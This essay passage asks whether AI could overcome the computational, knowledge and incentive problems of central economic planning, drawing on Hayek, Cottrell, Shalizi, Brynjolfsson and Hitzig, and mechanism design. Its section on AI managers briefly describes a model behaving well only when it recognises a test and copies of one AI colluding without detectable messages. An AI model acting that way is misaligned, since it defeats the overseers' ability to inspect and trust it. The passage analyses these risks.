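Boboc, a senior economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank, repeats Engelhardt's estimate in response to a *Financial Times* piece on AI and planning. He adds that computers ten billion times faster would still need about a billion years.

Engelhardt's problem is to distribute 80,000 kinds of finished goods among six billion people so as to maximize their total satisfaction. It leaves out production and has 480 trillion equations. A footnote gives the method as elimination, which takes (2/3)n³ − n/3 steps for n equations. At the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers of 2013, that would take about ten quintillion years. The estimate therefore assumes dense elimination, and it is so long almost entirely because the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of equations.

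Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, points out that elimination doesn't fit the problem because it can assign someone a negative amount of a good. His alternative starts with equal shares, then moves each good from people who would gain little from a bit more of it to people who would gain a lot. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of people times the number of goods. A desktop took about a minute for 10,000 people and 10,000 goods, and he estimates that a supercomputer would take five minutes for Engelhardt's full problem.

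Engelhardt largely accepted this. He and Cwik concede that elimination scales badly, but they object that Cottrell left out how goods affect each other's value. For example, a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. When they include such effects between every pair of goods, they estimate that the computation would take about eight minutes on the supercomputers of 2013. Boboc mentions neither the elimination method nor these corrections, so his readers would not learn that Engelhardt himself had reduced the estimate from quintillions of years to minutes.

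Cwik and Engelhardt then enlarge the problem to 8.2 billion people and firms and 373 million goods, the number listed on Amazon. They calculate that a single machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take 108,529 years to solve it. This appears to be a thousand times too long. Their own rule is that the time grows with the number of people and the square of the number of goods, and scaling up their earlier figure of eight minutes that way gives about 108 years.

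The 108-year estimate still assumes that every good affects the value of every other good for every person. If each good affected only 100 others, one round of the calculation would take about 15 minutes, if the machine could store and move the data fast enough.

Few planners would want to do this calculation anyway. Cottrell calls it absurd to suppose that planners could know how much satisfaction each person gets from each good, and notes that almost all socialist theorists leave consumer goods to some kind of market. That leaves the problem of planning production, which has far fewer unknowns but harder choices.

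Boboc also argues from the number of possible exchanges, since a million goods can form nearly 500 billion pairs. But a planner needs only a million shadow prices, one for each good, because they are all measured in the same unit.

### What linear models leave out

Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth tank takes the same resources as the first. Shalizi notes that the same family of methods still works when each extra unit needs more resources than the last. The methods run into serious trouble when each extra unit needs less, often because some resources must be committed before there is any output. His example is a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs a crew, fuel and a runway however little it carries.

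The tank workshop shows how this can mislead a planner who relies on shadow prices. Suppose it now makes only small tanks and needs a mould containing 60 tonnes of steel before it can make any large ones. Its 100 small tanks use all the labour and leave 50 tonnes of steel unused, so the shadow price is 3 for labour and zero for steel. At those prices the mould looks free, and each large tank seems to add 2 to the plan's value. But the mould would leave only 90 tonnes of steel for tanks, and any plan that includes it is worth at most 270, compared with 300 without it.

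A planner therefore has to compare combinations of projects, and the number of combinations doubles with each added project. A hundred yes-or-no projects allow about 10^30 combinations, and checking a billion billion of them every second would take about 40,000 years. Good software can rule out most combinations without checking each one, and it often finds a plan close to the best, but no known method is fast in every case. Investors in a market don't find the best combination either. Shalizi points out that economies of scale also produce monopolies and lock markets into whichever method got ahead first.

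Planning over time makes the problem larger. A calf takes about two years to become a milking cow, so a dairy plan has to start long before anyone drinks the milk. The basic input-output equation treats everything as happening in the same period. A planner can list milk this week and milk next week as separate goods, but by Shalizi's formula, doubling the number of dates multiplies the work by about 11.

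Uncertainty can enlarge the planning problem even faster. If each of the next ten seasons may or may not bring a drought, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a plan that prepares for all of them needs instructions for each. The practical alternative is to plan for the likely cases and recalculate often. Samothrakis proposes recalculating every night. This works for milk deliveries, but less well for a dam, because it can't be moved when the forecast changes.

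### Can markets solve what computers can't?

In a market, prices affect what people earn, earnings affect what they buy, and what they buy affects prices. A planner with a single aim avoids this circularity. In an equilibrium, prices, earnings and purchases are consistent with one another, and every market clears. Economists proved in the 1950s that an equilibrium exists under fairly broad conditions, but their proof gave no fast way to find one.

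Computer scientists have since shown that finding one is "PPAD-hard", even for some simple kinds of preferences. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but may take extremely long to solve. Solving one is like searching a building where each room has at most one door in and one door out. If you start in a room with only a way out and keep walking, you must eventually reach a room with only a way in, because there are finitely many rooms and you can't enter the same one twice. But there may be more rooms than atoms in the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as any search of this kind.

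The result is about the worst case, and fast methods exist for some kinds of preferences. It weakens the claim that markets solve a problem that computers can't, because if trading always led quickly to an equilibrium, a computer with all the data could find it by simulating the traders. It doesn't show that real markets fail, since they can supply food and tanks without reaching an exact equilibrium.

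Shalizi describes work by Rob Axtell on people who trade in pairs. They get close to an equilibrium in a time that grows only with about the square of the number of goods, which is faster than any central method Shalizi knew of, but which equilibrium they approach depends on the order of trades. A planner could take a similar shortcut by letting each unit ignore most of its effects on the others, though Shalizi observes that each unit would then look very much like a firm.

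### What faster computers would add

A thousandfold faster computer helps far more with some of these calculations than with others:

| Calculation | How the work grows | What the faster computer could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a sparse table | about n | 1,000 times as many goods |
| Dense elimination | n³ | 10 times as many goods |
| Linear programming, by Shalizi's formula | n^3.5 | 7 times as many goods |
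| Checking every combination of projects | 2^n | 10 more projects |

Computers have already answered the objection that planning requires too much arithmetic. Linear planning for a whole country may be within reach, though nobody has demonstrated it in full detail. Planning indivisible projects remains hard on any hardware. A superintelligence might help more by inventing better methods than by using faster computers, since skipping the zeros in the million-good table made it nearly 70 million times faster to solve. But most computer scientists suspect that no fast method exists for the hardest of these problems, in which case a superintelligence couldn't find one either. Shalizi notes that quantum computers offer no general solution.

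A plan that falls short of the optimum is still useful if it beats what people would otherwise get, and markets don't find the optimum either. Improving the plan also takes chips and electricity that have other uses. Finishing the 108-year calculation in one day would take about 830 gigawatts at the efficiency Cwik and Engelhardt assume, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity output. A sensible planner would stop well before the optimum, once those resources would do more good elsewhere than in improving the plan.

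## Could a planner obtain the knowledge that people hold locally?

The tank workshop's best plan was 50 large tanks and 50 small ones, assuming a large tank takes two tonnes of steel. Suppose it actually takes 2.5 tonnes because the welders cut rough edges off the plates, and nobody has told the planner. The plan then needs 50 × 2.5 + 50 = 175 tonnes, but the workshop has only 150. If it makes the large tanks first, the steel runs out after 25 small ones, and the output is worth 325 instead of the planned 400. With the right figure, the planner would have solved x + y = 100 and 2.5x + y = 150 and ordered about 33 large tanks and 67 small ones, worth about 367.

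The mistake also distorts the shadow prices. The planner thinks an extra tonne of steel is worth 2 to the workshop, but at the true optimum it is worth about 1.33. The planner would therefore take steel from a bridge where a tonne adds 1.5 and send it to the workshop, where it adds less.

The planner would soon notice this mistake, when the steel ran out, and could change the figure to 2.5. But it still wouldn't know about the rough edges, and the next delivery might come without them. So it matters how much of this knowledge a planner can get, and whether it arrives before circumstances change.

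### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945) argues in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that people hold the facts about resources, techniques and wants in scattered, incomplete and sometimes contradictory pieces. He grants that anyone who had all these facts would face only a problem of logic, but no single mind ever does. He therefore compares planning and competition by how much of this knowledge each can use. A central authority has to collect it, while people who plan separately only have to learn enough about each other to fit their plans together.

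The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Hayek accepts that an authority could probably assemble experts who have scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. He contrasts this with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or who has spare stock when supplies fail. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, which are cargo ships without a fixed route.

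Local facts matter because circumstances change every day. Hayek argues that even after a factory is built, its managers must struggle constantly to keep costs down, and that two factories with the same equipment can have very different costs. The statistics that reach a central planner also omit these facts, because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. He concludes that decisions that depend on such facts must be left to the "man on the spot".

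That person doesn't know what is happening elsewhere, but can respond to prices. Suppose the price of tin rises because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Like the cheesemaker in the drought, firms that use tin don't need to know the cause. They use less of it or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the people who use the substitutes adjust in turn. The price reflects how much tin is worth in its other uses and leaves out almost everything else, which is useful because nobody could take in all the details.

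Prices, as Hayek describes them, serve the same function as shadow prices. He says that even a single mind with all the data would need such numbers.

One of Hayek's reasons for doubting that a planner could get the data is weaker today. A planner in 1945 had to work with statistical totals, but a computer can now keep a separate record of every pallet of steel, with its location, grade and photograph. A sensor can show that a machine is idle, and an online exchange can list every half-empty ship. Much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind consists of facts that someone could write down in one line if they had a reason to.

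### Knowing more than we can tell

Other knowledge is harder to send because its holder cannot state it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay, explains his idea with a bicycle. Physicists can describe the many small steering corrections that keep a cyclist upright, but learning the physics doesn't teach anyone to ride.

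Some local knowledge is hard to put into words. A cheesemaker, for example, may press the curd with her thumb and decide to wait another ten minutes. If a planner asked her on a form exactly when curd is ready, she could answer honestly and still leave out most of what she knows.

Some economists of Hayek's Austrian school think a planner would fail even with a perfect way to collect information. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* argues that people create the relevant knowledge only as they produce and trade, so without a market there would be nothing to collect, whatever the technology. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, likewise conclude that faster computing cannot replace the discovery process of market competition.

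The Austrian claim that technology cannot give planners local knowledge is plausible for knowledge that competition creates, such as whether anyone will buy a new product. It is less plausible for facts that exist under any economic system, such as rough edges on steel plates. Dapprich and Greenwood accept that the Austrians have a distinctive idea of what markets do, but dispute their conclusion that technology makes no difference to planning. Experiments could at least partly answer how much local knowledge technology can capture.

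### What if AI can move the knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) makes the most detailed case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. Their model is about companies, but they also apply it to whole economies.

They build on the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. The theory starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything that might happen. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, the owner of an asset decides how the asset is used. Ownership therefore affects how much each partner could still earn if they fell out, which affects how much effort each puts in beforehand.

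Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two managers, who each run one café. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but nobody can write that effort into a contract. The managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters. The three later divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each the average of what they would add to the business over every order in which the three could join it.

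The two managers and headquarters can arrive in six orders. In two of them, a given manager arrives last and completes the business. In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager does. In the other three, she arrives before headquarters and so is on her own. Her reward for extra effort is therefore a third of what it adds to the whole business, plus a sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, plus half of what it adds when she works alone.

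Let v be the value of a little extra effort when she and headquarters have only her café to work with. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies this value by λ. If she owns her café, she can still get a fraction α of v without headquarters. Her share in the whole business is the same in both cases, so central ownership gives her more reason to make an effort if

λv/6 > v/6 + αv/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

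Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better whenever this condition holds, and sometimes when it doesn't. If a manager could get a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60% more valuable.

Local knowledge changes this result. Suppose each café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which she cannot pass on. Owning the cafés then doesn't improve headquarters' incentives, because headquarters can't run either café without its manager. But headquarters' ownership does weaken the managers' incentives, because it leaves them with nothing to fall back on. So the managers should own the cafés, which is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's version of Hayek's conclusion. If AI turns a manager's knowledge into data that headquarters can own, the first condition applies again.

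The second way AI favours the centre is by processing more information. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.1, coordination must make effort about eleven times as valuable if headquarters can keep track of only ten cafés. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination needs to make effort just over 10% more valuable.

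The model predicts bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. It is less informative about a planned economy, because it takes the gains from coordination as given. A café chain also buys milk and sells coffee at market prices, and a planner who replaced those markets wouldn't have those prices.

### The evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find the early evidence largely consistent with their predictions. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used forecasts of customer numbers in a computer system that decided when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Shop managers only had to carry out the instructions. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 it also had a system that automatically generated each store's orders, while managers at headquarters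 chose what the store would stock.

American retail has become more concentrated. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite evidence that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, and that large software investments preceded gains in market share.

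Most of these changes happened before today's AI, so they are evidence about computers and networks in general. Other causes, such as the private-equity takeovers the paper also describes, may have contributed. The cases do show that some of Hayek's local knowledge can reach headquarters. Headquarters can learn from till records that one neighbourhood is especially fond of peppermint ice cream without the shopkeeper reporting it, although those records come from sales in a market.

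Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decision-making will keep some advantages. AI trained on past data does badly in rare situations, and some decisions can't wait for a reply from the centre. Local decision-makers may also do better in turbulent periods. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. Hayek, however, did not see change as an exception, because he thought economic problems arise only from change.

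### Could AI spread knowledge outwards?

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that tacit knowledge often sits at headquarters. A franchise company has expertise in marketing and supply chains, while much of what its local managers do is already in the manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge easy to transfer, a café owner may no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task.

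Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but think the centre still has the advantage where local units depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb answers that coordination doesn't require central decisions. Shopify, for example, gives small sellers advanced tools for payments and logistics, but the sellers still run their own businesses. He also finds no reason in the paper to expect that only headquarters would have powerful AI, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

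In a footnote he questions whether the model supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism. By the same logic, he writes, AI that strengthens local businesses would signal a new era of entrepreneurial capitalism. The objection is fair, because the model compares two ways to own a business, and under both the business still trades with others.

In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the idea of AI-planned socialism a superficial critique of Hayek, who cared about adapting to change and creating new information as well as processing existing information. Acemoglu is more concerned about AI's centralising effect. He worries that a few companies could come to supply much of humanity's information through the same AI models, and he wants regulation to prevent this. He also warns that a well-informed central authority can be dangerous, citing Stalin, who had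 enough information during the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible.

### What self-driving cars learned

Driving is a good test of whether machines can acquire know-how that nobody has put into words. According to Cosmos Institute, Polanyi wrote that schooling in the theory of the motorcar can't replace a driver's skill. He was right that theory can't replace practice, but machines can learn from practice too. Self-driving taxis now carry paying passengers, and engineers didn't have to get drivers to explain everything they do, because they could train models on huge amounts of recorded driving.

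Several features of driving make this easier. Cameras and other sensors can pick up nearly everything that matters, and a serious mistake usually shows within seconds. Much of the skill is the same on millions of streets, so a company can pool the experience of its whole fleet. The cheesemaker's skill of judging curd by thumb may well be similar. A probe could measure how firm the curd is, and data from a few thousand batches might show which readings predict good cheese.

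The essay argues that a bank manager's judgement differs in kind from a driver's, because she is interpreting a person while a driver mostly responds to moving objects. When a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, the manager senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings. Training an AI on recordings wouldn't remove the need for human judgement, because somebody has to decide what to record and what counts as a sign of trustworthiness.

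People choose what a sensor records, but its data can still be useful, as it is in self-driving cars. If an AI that watched loan meetings through a camera predicted unpaid loans better than the bank manager does, a planner could use its predictions even if the AI understood nothing about people. The practical obstacles are more serious. Each bank has few such meetings to learn from, and it may take years to find out whether a borrower repays. Borrowers would also change how they sit and speak once they knew the camera affected their loan.

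*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a 2026 statement by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that AI can advance without people in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and no knowledge is hidden. A chef or shopkeeper, by contrast, keeps revising goals and methods, so a copy of what they know soon goes out of date. The company gives the example of Toyota, which in 2014 brought expert craftsmen back to its production lines so that its staff would keep learning things they could teach the machines.

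Thinking Machines builds tools for customising AI models, so the argument suits its business. But continual learning is a problem for any planner that copies workers' skills and then replaces the workers. The planner would need machines that keep experimenting once the workers are gone.

Even if a planner copies a skill perfectly, it may still lack the knowledge it needs of alternatives to current practice. Sensors in the tank workshop would record that a large tank takes 2.5 tonnes of steel. They wouldn't record that the welders could manage with 2.2 if they had wider plates, because nobody has tried it. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on planning with AI models, argues that data generated outside markets lack this kind of information and that only competitive bidding can reveal it. The second claim seems too strong, since a planner could send one workshop wider plates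 and see what happens. But trials use steel and time, and firms in a market run many of them without waiting for a planner to think of them.

Self-driving cars also show that capturing knowledge centrally doesn't have to centralise decisions. A company can train one model for its whole fleet, but each car has to brake on its own because there is no time to wait for instructions from a central computer. In the same way, AI might replace Hayek's "man on the spot" with a machine that still makes decisions locally.

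### Planning for equals

If every workshop and bank has a capable AI, the planner has to account for many agents that may be as clever as itself. Hayek's *The Sensory Order*, a 1952 book on psychology, suggests that it cannot do this in full detail. Hayek argues that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. An object with ten yes-or-no properties, for example, can be any of 1,024 kinds, and a complete classifier needs a different response to each. He concludes that no mind can fully explain another of equal complexity, or itself.

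Counting responses exaggerates the difficulty, because ten on-off switches can represent all 1,024 kinds. But a planner would still need to store a full model of each agent, and if its computer were no bigger than any agent's, it couldn't hold a million such models.

Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) applies a similar argument to planning and credits the economist Don Lavoie. The post grants that today's computers might be able to run a small economy of the year 1800. But firms and individuals now use AI to make their own decisions, which a planner has to take into account. More computing power therefore makes the economy more complex as well as the planner more capable. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) repeats the argument and predicts millions of AI agents that buy, sell and try to outwit each other.

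The argument is about organising an economy perfectly, which markets don't do either. It also assumes that no AI gets far ahead of the rest. A reader of the 2018 post objected that a planner may not need a full model of anyone. For example, you can guess what a friend wants for lunch without being as clever as your friend.

Hayek distinguishes explaining the principle behind something from explaining its details. Physicists understand how waves form, for example, but will probably never predict the exact shape of a particular ocean wave. This distinction leaves room for a planner to predict how much milk a city will drink without predicting what each household will do. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes Cass Sunstein's argument that AI's limits in predicting things like romance and personal achievement are the old problem of central planning in a new form. But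 a planner doesn't need to predict those things to decide how much milk to deliver.

Totals are easier to predict because individual surprises partly cancel out. Suppose a million households each drink ten litres a week on average, typically varying by five litres. If they vary independently, the total of ten million litres typically varies by only 5,000 litres, or 0.05%. But if they tend to vary together even slightly, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two households, the typical variation rises to about 500,000 litres, or 5%. Purchases by AI shopping agents that read the same news and run on the same few models might well be more correlated than that. The planner could run those models too, but it wouldn't have the private information that each household gives its agent.

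In his 1945 essay, Hayek argues that economic totals are stable mainly because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. A planner who relies on these totals but takes away people's freedom to adjust may make them less predictable.

A plan also needs more detail than a forecast. Another reader of the 2018 post imagined a planner that sees no difference between copper and silver for making some product, so it expects half the firms to ask for each. The firms' AIs notice an advantage to copper that is too small to appear in the planner's model, and they all ask for copper. When the planner rations copper, they all switch to silver. The first reader answered that the planner needn't predict what firms will ask for, because it can give them silver and tell them what to make. This would stop the switching, but the planner would not use whatever the firms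 knew about copper.

By the end of the exchange, the reader who had defended the planner agreed that the better question is whether one central AI can outperform many local AIs of equal strength. A central AI can account for connections between workshops that are not visible from any one workshop. The local AIs have information about the rough edges on the steel, and they can trade with each other without sending it to anyone.

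## Would participants report truthfully, and who would try new things?

The welders who cut rough edges off the steel plates know how much steel a tank takes. Cameras and AI may make this easy to report, but if the planner responds with a harder target, the welders are better off keeping it to themselves. Advocates of planning acknowledge this problem. Boettke and Candela, in *Problem with Technosocialism*, quote Cockshott and Cottrell's view that planning needs "the right measures and incentives" as well as good computers, so that people have a reason to supply accurate information. Even honest reports would cover only what people already know, and an economy also needs someone to try new things and learn what nobody knows yet.

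### Why producers hide what they can do

Suppose the tank workshop can make 100 tanks a year, but the planner thinks it can make only 80 and sets that as the target. The manager earns 10 dollars for each tank above the target and loses 10 for each tank below it. Each extra tank takes effort that she values at 3 dollars. If the target stays at 80 for five years, she gains 7 dollars on each of 20 extra tanks every year, or 700 dollars in total.

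Now suppose the planner sets each year's target at the previous year's output. If she makes 100 tanks every year, she earns 200 dollars in the first year and nothing afterwards, while the extra effort costs her 60 dollars a year. After five years she is 100 dollars worse off than if she had made 80 tanks every year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) calls basing future targets partly on current performance an "almost universal feature of economic planning".

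A more intelligent planner would still face the ratchet effect, because it arises when the planner responds sensibly to new information. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) model a planner who cannot promise to keep a firm's terms unchanged. Only the firm knows how productive it is, so a productive firm can pass for a less productive one by producing less. To get the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to offer a larger initial bonus than would be best if the two dealt with each other only once.

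Truthful reporting costs the planner money even when it deals with each firm only once. Freixas and colleagues assume that each dollar the planner pays a firm costs society more than a dollar, for instance because it has to be raised through taxes. The best bonus is then below the shadow price of output. A higher bonus would increase output, but it would also pay productive firms more for output they would have produced anyway.

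A planner could remove the manager's reason to hide capacity by fixing her target for five years, but it would have to ignore what it learned during that time. That conflicts with proposals such as Samothrakis's to recalculate the plan every night. The better a planner is at using the latest figures, the more a manager can lose by producing more, because the planner can raise her target in response.

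Firms in market economies have the same problem with their own staff, as Bhaskar points out in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. Rival employers help to limit it. In the experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none when there was. A worker who has shown how much she can do may be able to leave if her employer raises her target, but if one planner employs everyone, she has no other employer to move to. The damage the effect does among senior managers is less certain, because the tests in earlier studies can find it where it doesn't exist, as Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect*.

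### Losses that somebody else pays

A private firm that keeps losing money eventually runs out of lenders and closes, but a planner can keep covering a state firm's losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to save steel and more reason to ask for big projects. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) reviews the research.

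A planner that calculates correctly can still end up rescuing a bad project. Suppose a manager proposes a new dairy for $10 million. Halfway through, it turns out to need another $10 million, and the finished dairy will be worth only $15 million. The planner would have refused if it had known the full cost was $20 million, but now that the first $10 million is gone, spending another $10 million to get something worth $15 million is a good decision. A manager who wants a dairy to run can predict this and leave the second $10 million out of the proposal.

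A superintelligence would make the same calculation and finish the dairy. To discourage such proposals, it would have to commit to abandoning half-built dairies even when they are worth finishing. Private lenders can have the same problem, and governments in market economies rescue banks and carmakers. Under a single planner, however, every firm's survival depends on the same authority, so any manager can hope for a rescue.

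### Rules that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. The simplest example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose three dairies want the same stirring vat, which is worth $10,000 to the first, $7,000 to the second and $4,000 to the third. If they all report honestly, the first dairy gets the vat, pays $7,000 and gains $3,000. It can't lower the price by reporting less than $10,000, because the second dairy's report sets the price. If it reports less than $7,000, it loses the vat and the $3,000 gain. Either of the other dairies could win only by reporting more than $10,000, and would then pay $10,000 for a vat worth less than that to it. So none of them can gain by lying.

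The same idea works for more complicated decisions. Each participant pays the amount by which its presence reduces what the others get. Without the first dairy, the vat would produce 7 for the second, so the first pays 7. The other two pay nothing, because the vat would go to the first dairy with or without them. *Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture slides, proves that under a family of such rules, called Groves mechanisms, honesty is always a participant's best choice and the resulting allocation has the greatest total value.

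These rules work only if participants care about the payments. If the planner covers a dairy's losses, the dairy can report that the vat is worth a million and let the planner pay. This arrangement, called a soft budget constraint, weakens the incentive to report honestly as well as the incentive to limit spending.

The rules are also vulnerable to collusion. If the second dairy agrees to report nothing, the first pays 4 instead of 7 and can share the saving of 3 with it, while both reports look ordinary to the planner.

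Returning the payment to the participants can also give them a reason to lie. Suppose the planner has no use for the 7 thousand dollars and divides it equally among the three dairies. The second dairy now gains by reporting 9, because the first then pays 9 and each dairy receives 3 instead of 2.33. William Vickrey, the economist who first analysed the second-price auction, showed that no rule can always give people a reason to be honest whatever the others do, reach an efficient result and work without outside money. Later economists found rules whose payments balance if each participant expects the others to be honest, but some participants may expect to lose by taking part.

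### When two traders can't agree

Private traders can refuse a deal they expect to lose from. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this freedom can prevent worthwhile trades. They consider one seller and one buyer of a single indivisible object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap. The traders care only about their average gain. If both are free to refuse and no outsider adds money, no bargaining rules can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

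For example, suppose a dairy wants to sell a used vat that could be worth anything from 0 to 1,000 dollars to the dairy or to the buyer, with every value equally likely. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. If the dairy values the vat at 500 dollars, it does best to ask for about 583, and a buyer who values it at 700 does best to offer 550. They don't trade, although both would have gained at any price between 500 and 700.

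In this example, no other rules do better on average. A sale happens only when the buyer values the vat at least 250 dollars more than the seller does. This blocks 44% of the sales that would benefit both sides, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so the traders lose only about 16% of the possible total. An outsider would have to contribute at least 167 dollars per pair of traders to make every worthwhile sale happen, which is as much as an average pair could gain from trading.

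A superintelligence couldn't get around this by inventing a cleverer way to bargain. Whatever two traders would do under complicated rules, a computer could do for them once they told it their true values. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore ruled out every scheme by ruling out those in which people report honestly to a coordinator.

The impossibility result holds only under certain conditions, though. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, cites work by the economist Preston McAfee showing that the result can also fail when traders can divide the goods. A planner that sets prices, as Lange's board did, avoids the problem for a single vat if it settles for the sales that both sides accept at the set price. But *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with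 Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns when there are several units or several kinds of goods.

The theorem is about voluntary trade, so it is at least as much of a problem for markets as for planning. A planner has an advantage here because it can subsidise the sale or force both sides to take part, and a private trader usually can't do either. But people who expect to lose by taking part have a reason to hide their vats from the planner, and the proof ignores this possibility because it assumes that everyone knows the vat exists.

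### When the participants are machines

These arguments apply to any agents, human or not, that have private information and separate aims. Using AI systems as managers helps only if it changes one of those two conditions.

Inspecting AI managers could reduce their private information. A planner could read an AI manager's records, or test it on thousands of invented cases, which isn't possible with a human manager, to see whether it reports a lower capacity when a high figure would lead to a harder target. However, researchers can't yet reliably predict what a large AI model will do by examining its internal numbers, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well only during it.

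A planner could also put copies of one AI in two similar workshops and compare their reports. If one says that a tank takes 2 tonnes of steel and the other says 2.5, the planner knows to check their steel use. But copies may also find it easier to collude. If copies of the same AI bid for all three dairies and care about their combined profit, each can consider what it would do in the others' place and conclude that they will bid low. They don't need to exchange messages that an inspector could find.

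AI managers would have no reason to mislead the planner if they all shared the goal of making the plan succeed, but someone would have to build systems that reliably have this goal. People would still have their own aims, which could conflict with the planner's. Welders could keep spare plates out of the camera's view, and a household might not confide in a shopping agent that served the planner first.

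AI might help most by making a planner's promises more credible. A planner could publish its program so workshop managers could check that it doesn't use last year's output to set this year's target. A ministry can't offer that kind of proof about its officials' intentions. Managers would still have to trust whoever can change the program.

### Finding out what nobody knows yet

If everyone reported honestly, a planner would have a very good picture of what people already make and want. But Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, argues that competition matters because it reveals what nobody knows beforehand, such as which firm has found a better product or a cheaper method. He compares it to a race, which nobody would hold if they already knew who would win. People even learn through competition which things are scarce, or useful at all.

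He admits that a computer with all the facts could produce more than a market does, but nobody knows how to supply it with those facts. So he again compares the market only with methods that people could use. His case for markets therefore depends on the alternatives, which AI may improve.

Hayek thought that nobody could test the value of competition in the cases that matter, since nobody knows what a market has failed to discover. An experimenter could hide some facts and see whether competition revealed them, but he doubted that this would be worth the effort. The economist Vernon Smith had already begun such experiments with laboratory auctions in the 1960s, and Smith (2015) looks back on this work in *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’*. In these experiments, the experimenter privately tells each participant what a good is worth or costs, then watches whether trading reaches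 the right price. The results can show that a market brings together scattered facts, but not that it leads people to invent products the experimenter hasn't thought of.

The economist Israel Kirzner explained discovery by alertness, his term for noticing an opportunity that others have overlooked. Cosmos Institute retells his story of a mother who can't calm her teething child. A salesman sells her a toy for five dollars, and it delights the child, but it is only a clear container of marbles that she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts she needed but didn't see what to do with them.

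This story is a better argument against a ministry than against an AI. An AI with a list of what was in the kitchen could propose a hundred toys in a few seconds. It would have difficulty choosing which of them to try, and which of the many problems in people's homes to work on.

### The Walkman

Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 despite objections from the rest of the company. According to Cosmos Institute, Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, however portable it was. But Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

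That argument is convincing about surveys but less so about data in general, since Morita also relied on what he had observed, and a planner with cameras could have seen the same stereos on the same beaches. He also overruled his colleagues from the top of a large organisation, much as a planner might. But because he worked in a market, he didn't need permission from anyone outside Sony. If Sony had refused, another firm could have tried the idea, whereas a refusal from the only planner would have ended it.

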